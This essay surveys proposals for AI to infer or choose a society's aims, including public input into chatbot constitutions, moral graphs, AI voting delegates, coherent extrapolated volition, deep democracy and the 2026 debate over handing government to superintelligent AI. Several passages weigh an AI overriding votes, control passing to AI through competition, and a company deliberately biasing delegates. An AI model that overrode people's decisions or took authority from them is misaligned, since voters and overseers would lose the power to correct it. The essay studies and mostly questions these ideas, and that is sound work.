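If AI replaced most human workers, they expect voters to tax its owners heavily. Even if one company owned all the AI, they write, expropriating that company would be politically easy. That assumes the company would obey the law, and if Michael Dickens is right, a company with a superintelligent AI wouldn't have to. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Salib say that no institution has ever dominated the world in that way, but none has had a superintelligent AI.

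They accept that liberal institutions would have to change, perhaps radically. To stop people from creating AI voters to win elections, they suggest denying votes to AIs that merely serve their owners, or limiting AIs' total share of the vote. They think many such rules would belong in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

### Aiming at agency

Another argument from 2026 is that institutions should aim at agency, meaning people's capacity to pursue whatever they come to want. It has five steps:

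1. People who tell a society what to maximise, whether the salvation of souls or a workers' paradise, tend to choose something that suits themselves.
2. The aim should therefore come from the whole population. But people report their wants inaccurately, and existing institutions have shaped those wants.
3. What matters is whether people decades from now will regret how their society developed, which nobody can measure today.
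4. Their wants may vary enormously, so institutions should rule out only what is almost certainly bad.
5. The best aim for now is to increase capacities that will be useful whatever people turn out to want.

An example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose permanently banning a practice would prevent 4 units of harm if the practice is bad, but would do 100 units of harm if people later came to value it. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance that they will value it is below about 4%. If later voters could lift the ban, a mistaken ban would do much less harm, so the argument applies mainly to rules that are hard to change. Allowing a practice can also be irreversible. If a government lets a company drain a wetland or wipe out a species, later generations lose options, so keeping options open sometimes requires strict rules.

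The first step is overstated, since many British people who campaigned against slavery gained nothing from ending it. But it is a fair warning about capture. People of many faiths and parties could support health and education as aims, because both are useful for almost any kind of life.

Agency still needs a measure before it can guide a budget. The nearest existing one is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which grew out of Sen's work on what people are able to do and be. It gives a country scores between 0 and 1 for length of life (L), education (E) and income (Y), and combines them as

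HDI = (L × E × Y)^(1/3).

The UN's experts chose, without a vote, to give the formula's three parts equal weight. A government that aimed at agency would also have to choose weights, and decide whose agency to put first when people's interests conflict. For example, the Amish parents wanted the freedom to maintain their way of life, but two more years of school might have given their children more freedom to leave it.

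## Having AI infer or choose what society should aim at

Any government that sets national aims has to find out what millions of people want. AI systems can already sort more written opinions than any team of officials could read, and they can guess how people would answer questions those people were never asked. Some writers would go further and let AI choose the aims. The proposals differ mainly in how much people still decide, and the most modest only let the public help write the rules for a chatbot.

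### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, worked with a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project to let members of the public draft a "constitution", a set of principles for training a model. They called the exercise Collective Constitutional AI, and it went roughly like this:

1. About 1,000 people, a rough cross-section of American adults, used Polis, a website where users propose short statements and vote on one another's.
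2. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Software divided the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike.
4. The organisers kept the statements that did well in both groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles.
5. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own, and compared them.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social group.

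In the fourth step, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the two probabilities. A statement that 74% of each group supports scores 0.55. One that 95% of one group and 55% of the other support scores 0.52, even though slightly more people support it overall if the groups are the same size. This method is better at finding common ground than at settling disputes. The statements that did not get support from both groups included one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Those statements come much closer to ranking a society's aims than a general wish for honest answers does.

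The exercise had little lasting effect on Claude. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a similar project called "collective alignment". It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible chatbot answers to contested questions and explain their rankings. The rankings mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. For example, it refused to loosen its limits on political material tailored to particular audiences because it feared mass political targeting. Ranking actual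 answers is easier than judging abstract principles, and the method resembles Peter McCluskey's suggestion for defining a national index.

Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that companies decide whether and how to use such input, which makes it little more than market research. He adds that the companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. Both points are fair. OpenAI may have had a good reason to overrule its participants on political targeting, but nobody outside the company could reverse that decision.

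The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, grades how much decision-making power a company gives the public. At level 0, the company decides everything alone. Just above that, a public process informs its decisions. At higher levels, the results bind the company, and at level 5 the public also controls which questions are considered and how the process works. The framework has separate criteria for whether participants are representative and well informed, because a company could give real power to a badly run process. Both companies' projects belong near the bottom. To move up, a company would have to promise in advance to follow the public's decision on some questions and let outsiders check that its models complied. No leading company appears to have made such a promise about its main models.

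### Moral graphs and generative social choice

Researchers have also looked for better ways to use what people write. In 2024, with funding from OpenAI, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried to find out which values people consider wiser than others. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

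1. A chatbot interviewed each participant and asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice. Someone who began with "tell her it's wrong" might end by saying that the girl should look honestly at what her faith means to her.
2. The chatbot wrote up the underlying value on a card.
3. Other participants read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.
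4. Where enough of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.
5. They ranked the values by their incoming arrows, counting an arrow for more if it came from a value that itself ranked highly.

The result is a moral graph, in which a value that few people start with can still rank first if many people see it as an improvement on their own. The method is therefore meant to measure what people want on reflection. About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

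However, a language model wrote the stories, and a skilful writer can make almost any change of mind look like growth. The graph also ranks values for one situation at a time. For a town facing a new factory, it might show that people think it is wiser to care for future residents than to want quick money, but not how many jobs they would give up for cleaner air. The institute has since extended its work from chatbots to institutions such as markets and governments.

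Generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the assumption that voters choose from a fixed list. A language model writes the options. It also predicts how much each person would like a given statement, on the basis of what that person has already written. To find five statements that represent 100 people, the procedure is:

1. Look for the statement that 20 people would like most, judging each candidate by the least enthusiastic of its 20 strongest supporters.
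2. Assign that statement to those 20 and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, until everyone has a statement.

Fish and her colleagues proved that if the model does both jobs perfectly, the result is fair to groups in the sense that no 20 people would all give some other statement at least a certain score, say 7 out of 10, while each rating their assigned statement below that score. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, more than four in five American participants felt well represented by five statements. Later work, published in 2025, extends the guarantee to models that make mistakes.

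This method describes disagreement without resolving it. If 60 people want growth and 40 want nature, about three of the statements will favour growth and two will favour nature, and somebody still has to decide what the country should do. The method would be most useful at the start of a citizens' assembly or a parliamentary debate, where a fair summary of public opinion is hard to get.

### Learning values from behaviour

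Another approach is to watch what people do. AI researchers often assume that people choose the option they prefer more often than not, but make mistakes. A common version gives the odds of choosing A over B as

P(A) / P(B) = e^(β(u_A − u_B)).

Here u_A and u_B are how much the person values each option, and β is how reliably she acts on her values. Suppose she takes the train instead of driving three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so β(u_A − u_B) is about 1.1. She may strongly prefer the train but often fail to plan ahead, or she may prefer it only slightly and plan very well. Watching her make the same choice another thousand times wouldn't show which is true.

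In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's aims. Any behaviour could come from someone who pursues her aims perfectly or from someone with exactly the opposite aims who always does the wrong thing. They proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such absurd ones. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and those are partly assumptions about what is good for them. For example, someone has to decide whether a smoker who keeps buying cigarettes enjoys smoking or is failing to stop.

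Social media companies infer what people want from what they click on. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for people with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm chose more posts that expressed anger or attacked political opponents. Users didn't prefer the political posts it chose, so their clicks didn't accurately reflect what they wanted.

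Behaviour is an even worse guide to a society's aims. Few people do anything that shows how they would weigh harm in 2100 against income today. What they buy depends on how much money they have. If a woman votes for foreign aid but never gives to charity, an AI would infer that she is generous or indifferent depending on whether it was trained on her ballots or her bank statements.

### AI delegates

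In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving every citizen a software delegate that learns her views and votes on laws for her. The delegate could study hundreds of bills a year, which no citizen has time to do, and citizens would no longer have to accept one party's whole platform to get the part they like.

The best evidence on whether software can predict people's views comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues. In 2024 they interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to predict that person's answers to a long social survey. The model got about 69% of the answers right. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

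Errors like these matter less if they cancel out. Suppose 55% of citizens support a carbon tax, and delegates misjudge one supporter in five and one opponent in five. The delegates will report 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% support, and the tax will still pass. But if they misjudge one supporter in five and only one opponent in twenty, they will report 46%, and the tax will fail. If most delegates run on the same company's model, they are likely to share errors that favor one side, and the company could introduce such an error deliberately.

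Each citizen could inspect her delegate's votes and correct it, as users of Habermolt can correct the agents that debate for them. If she never checks, she may not notice for years that it has misunderstood her. Checking every vote would save her little time, so a sensible compromise would be to check a random sample and keep the power to override. Even an accurate delegate repeats the views she held when she trained it, whereas people who have to vote sometimes learn something that changes their minds.

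### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, wanted to avoid freezing people's present opinions. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would:

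1. model what each person believes and values, and how they reason;
2. predict how their wishes would change with more knowledge, more thought and more time spent growing together with other people;
3. look for wishes on which these predictions agree;
4. act on those, requiring more agreement to do something than to hold back.

An AI that infers what society should aim at might correct voters' moral errors. The citizens of ancient Athens voted on nearly everything and kept slaves. An AI that followed their votes would have preserved slavery, but one that worked out what they would have thought after hearing from the slaves might have ended it.

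But the predictions may disagree or depend on arbitrary details. Someone who studies economics and then spends a year with farmers whose land has flooded may weigh growth and safety differently from someone who does the same things in the opposite order. Philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas shift with the order in which they read the dilemmas. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that anyone has a coherent extrapolated volition, because each person is "a coalition of wills wrestling for control". That seems too strong, since people with mixed feelings about many things can still be sure that they don't want a famine. But it is a good objection to expecting agreement on disputed aims, which are the ones a society most needs help with.

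The proposal is also very hard to check, because nobody can observe what people would want after a thousand years of reflection. Yudkowsky considered letting a human "Last Judge" see the outcome and veto it, but not change it. That might stop an obvious disaster. It would be less useful if the outcome were merely strange, because the judge might veto an improvement, as a fifth-century Athenian might have vetoed the end of slavery.

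Suppose an AI says that the French would, on reflection, want a high carbon tax, and the French vote against it. If the vote stands, voters still choose the aims and the AI only advises them. If the AI can override the vote, it rules the French according to what hypothetical, more reflective versions of them would want. A supporter of this approach could say that the vote is evidence of what people would want on reflection, and that the AI should take it into account. But then someone has to decide how much the vote should count, and if the AI decides that too, the French can't correct it.

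In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that aiming a first superintelligent AI at anything this complicated was far beyond anyone's ability. He now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

### Deep democracy

A society could also give up trying to find one right set of values. In August 2025 the philosopher Tyler John proposed "deep democracy", in which advanced AI would serve everyone's values in proportion, including those that lose elections. His argument goes roughly like this:

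1. Any moral view may be badly wrong, including the majority's and that of the people who build the AI.
2. The best futures may be a narrow target, so a society guided by the wrong view could miss most of the value it might have achieved.
3. Nobody can be sure which view is right, but with billions of people in the world, some probably hold one that is close.
4. If AI serves only the winning view, the right one may get nothing.
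5. If it serves them all, the right view gets at least part of what it asks for, and perhaps most of it, because different views often ask for different things.

The argument depends heavily on its last step. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, and each view's chance of being right equals its share of supporters. If the larger group controls everything, the right view has a 60% chance of getting everything. If the two groups divide everything 60 to 40, the right view gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. Sharing lowers the average slightly but guarantees the right view at least 40%. But if one group mainly wants to protect nature on Earth and the other mainly wants people to settle other planets, an AI might give each group 90% of what it wants, so the right view would get 90% whichever it was.

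Critics have objected that John's proposal is underspecified. Suppose 70 people want to keep a valley wild and 30 want to dam it. The AI could add up their preferences and keep the whole valley wild. It could give the second group 30% of the valley, where a dam might be useless. Or it could hold a lottery with a 30% chance of a dam. Each of these arguably serves people's values in proportion to how many hold them. The proposal also needs a rule for people whose deepest wish is that heretics suffer, and a rule for whether to count the values people have now or the ones they would have on reflection.

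Another objection is that groups that want different things may be able to trade with each other, with no need for an AI to measure anyone's values. That would be simpler and harder to abuse, and it is close to what Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib recommend. But as in any market, the result would depend on how wealth was divided at the start. Giving everyone an equal share and then letting them trade would achieve much of what John wants, provided the law stopped people from extracting payments by threatening to do something horrible.

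### The state as a service

The writer Scott Alexander defended a handover in an essay of October 2026, *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he distinguishes two ideas that critics tend to confuse. Successionism holds that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth, even at their expense. Handoverism holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that AI in positions of control might serve those interests best, if it is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals people intended. Alexander finds the second idea plausible. His case treats the state as a service that could be automated, and in outline it goes like this:

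1. People need a state for what it provides, such as courts, defence and help for the poor.
2. They already let machines provide other services when machines do it better, without feeling that the machines rule them.
3. A sufficiently capable and aligned AI would run the state better than politicians and officials do.
4. People who care about their own interests would then have good reason to let it.

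Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes five versions of this idea: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Night watchman" is an old term for a state that only protects people from violence and fraud. Teslo thinks he favours the last version, God. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

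The comparison with a service works for the information problem. If an AI could work out which teaching methods help children most, there would be little reason to prefer a minister's guess. But a state also decides which services to provide and who should pay for them. Deciding how much to spend on hospitals instead of schools, for example, is part of the value problem. Alexander's argument for having AI run services doesn't show that it should also make these decisions, although in his God version, AI does both.

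### Tasks, policies and aims

People can delegate a task to AI, such as driving a car or drafting a tax form. They can delegate policy, by setting an aim and letting AI decide how to meet it, much as New Zealand's government sets an inflation target and leaves interest rates to its central bank. Or they can let AI choose the aims. Only the last leaves AI to decide what society should value, but the boundaries between the three aren't sharp.

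Even a task can involve a choice of values. If a city's driverless cars slow down a little and each of a million trips takes a minute longer, passengers lose almost two years in total. Somebody has to decide how many deaths the change must prevent to be worth the lost time. The city delegates only the driving if it sets that rule itself, but if it tells the company to "drive safely" and never looks at the details, it also delegates part of an aim.

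Choosing policy can turn into choosing aims, as it did when the European Central Bank set its own inflation target. An AI told to make people healthier would have to decide whether an extra year of life is worth giving up wine. People can limit this if the AI must refer such choices to them and they can take back the job of choosing policy.

Taking control back from AI gets harder as people forget how to do the work. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Writing code is a task, and Anthropic's staff can still reject the results. But Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. Voters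 might then keep the legal right to correct the machines but be unable to tell when to use it.

### Replies to the case for a handover

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover of power to an AI, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one.

Her question about proof matters most if the handover is permanent. Suppose handing over would be worth 100 if the AI is as good as it seems and nothing if it isn't, while continued human government would be worth 60. If people are 70% sure of the AI, handing over has an expected value of 70 and looks better than keeping control. But suppose that waiting twenty years would lose 1% of the total value and reveal whether the AI was good. People could then hand over if it was and keep control if it wasn't, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100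 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, or about 87 after the loss from waiting. No test would be that reliable, but a much weaker one would still be worth waiting for when nobody can undo the decision.

People in the industry often defend a handover by saying that waiting isn't possible. Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who said a handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. He defends a handover the way Churchill defended democracy, as the least bad option. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of AI safety researchers outside the companies hold some version of this view and that it is more common among people in core roles inside them, though this is only one newcomer's impression.

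Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, largely accepts that reasoning but draws a different conclusion. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls a handover unwanted and a bad solution, but thinks the alternatives people suggest are worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to do great harm. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

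Competition might make human control unstable. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz writes that organisations that commit themselves to AI have done best for decades, and that they tend to give more and more of themselves to it whatever their original goals. If companies or countries that let AI decide keep beating those that don't, control may pass to AI without anyone choosing it. This is a strong reason to doubt that voters can keep control just by wanting to, but a weaker reason to hand it over deliberately and permanently, because competitors that can't agree to slow down may also be unable to agree on which AI should rule them.

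Jack Despain Zhou objects to the whole idea. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every person, every group and every AI contains competing wills, so none of them can be perfectly aligned even with itself.
2. No settlement between those wills lets all of them win.
3. A permanent peace therefore creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it.
4. So nobody should trust any single power with authority over everyone.

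The third step is the most important, and it resembles Adam Przeworski's account of why losers accept elections, which depends on their having another chance. It applies fully to an AI that rules permanently, but hardly at all to one that runs the tax office until voters decide otherwise. A supporter of deep democracy might add that a ruler who gave everyone 90% of what they wanted would leave few real losers. Zhou would probably not be satisfied, because he also objects to someone else deciding how his life is arranged, however well they govern. He writes, "I do not consent," and wants a future in which people improve themselves.

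### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument reached the news in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said a consensus had formed among some employees that people will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also reported that a slide from several years earlier, revealed in litigation, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

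Leaders of rival companies had already criticised the idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI had given a lecture against what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will take over running governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think it is inevitable rather than good. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

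Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views about letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. Castro reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios stands by Mills's article, which it published. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

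Most of the remarks that Mills attributes to Amodei fit this distinction. When Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, he could have been talking about tasks, and he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because it describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That goes well beyond a task, although he presented it as one possibility and wrote that the rules could derive from human values.

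The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests he supports a handover, and that other leaders of the company have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz disagrees and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval. The public record supports Amodei's claim that he opposes AI government now. It doesn't show what his employees believe, since Mills's sources are anonymous, or what the company would do if it had an AI it trusted completely.

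Lovely argues that if AI must answer to democratic processes, voters should first be asked whether to build a machine that can replace human labour. This criticism doesn't depend on what Amodei privately thinks. Lovely points out that Amodei has said joint oversight by democratic governments will take years, yet expects extremely powerful AI perhaps as early as next year. Amodei said in February that legislatures might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this yet because they are too slow. On that timetable, a company would set the AI's aims before people got a say in them.

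### What the public thinks of AI rule

Polls suggest that most Americans would reject a handover. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 of them about the futures that AI companies describe as success. As Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, words the results:

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
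| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

Other polls have broadly similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten respondents wanted AI kept under human control. But the wording makes a large difference. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with its own question, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

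An older survey found more support by asking about a smaller change. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliament members and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe 51% were in favour, and in China 75%, while 60% of Americans were against. People who dislike their politicians may support this without wanting AI to choose their country's aims. The proposal would also leave most seats with people.

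"All major decisions" could cover policies as well as aims, so the 68% figure doesn't show whether people care more about keeping control of policies or of aims. Teslo concludes that Americans reject even AI that works as its makers hope. Some probably do, because they want people to govern themselves. Others may not believe that a superintelligent AI would treat them well, whatever they were asked to assume.

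Some people in Stockholm changed their minds about charging drivers after the city tried it, and a supporter of handover might argue that people would do the same after living under a good AI. But Stockholm's voters decided after a seven-month trial had ended, and a permanent handover would not let people try AI rule before deciding whether to keep it.
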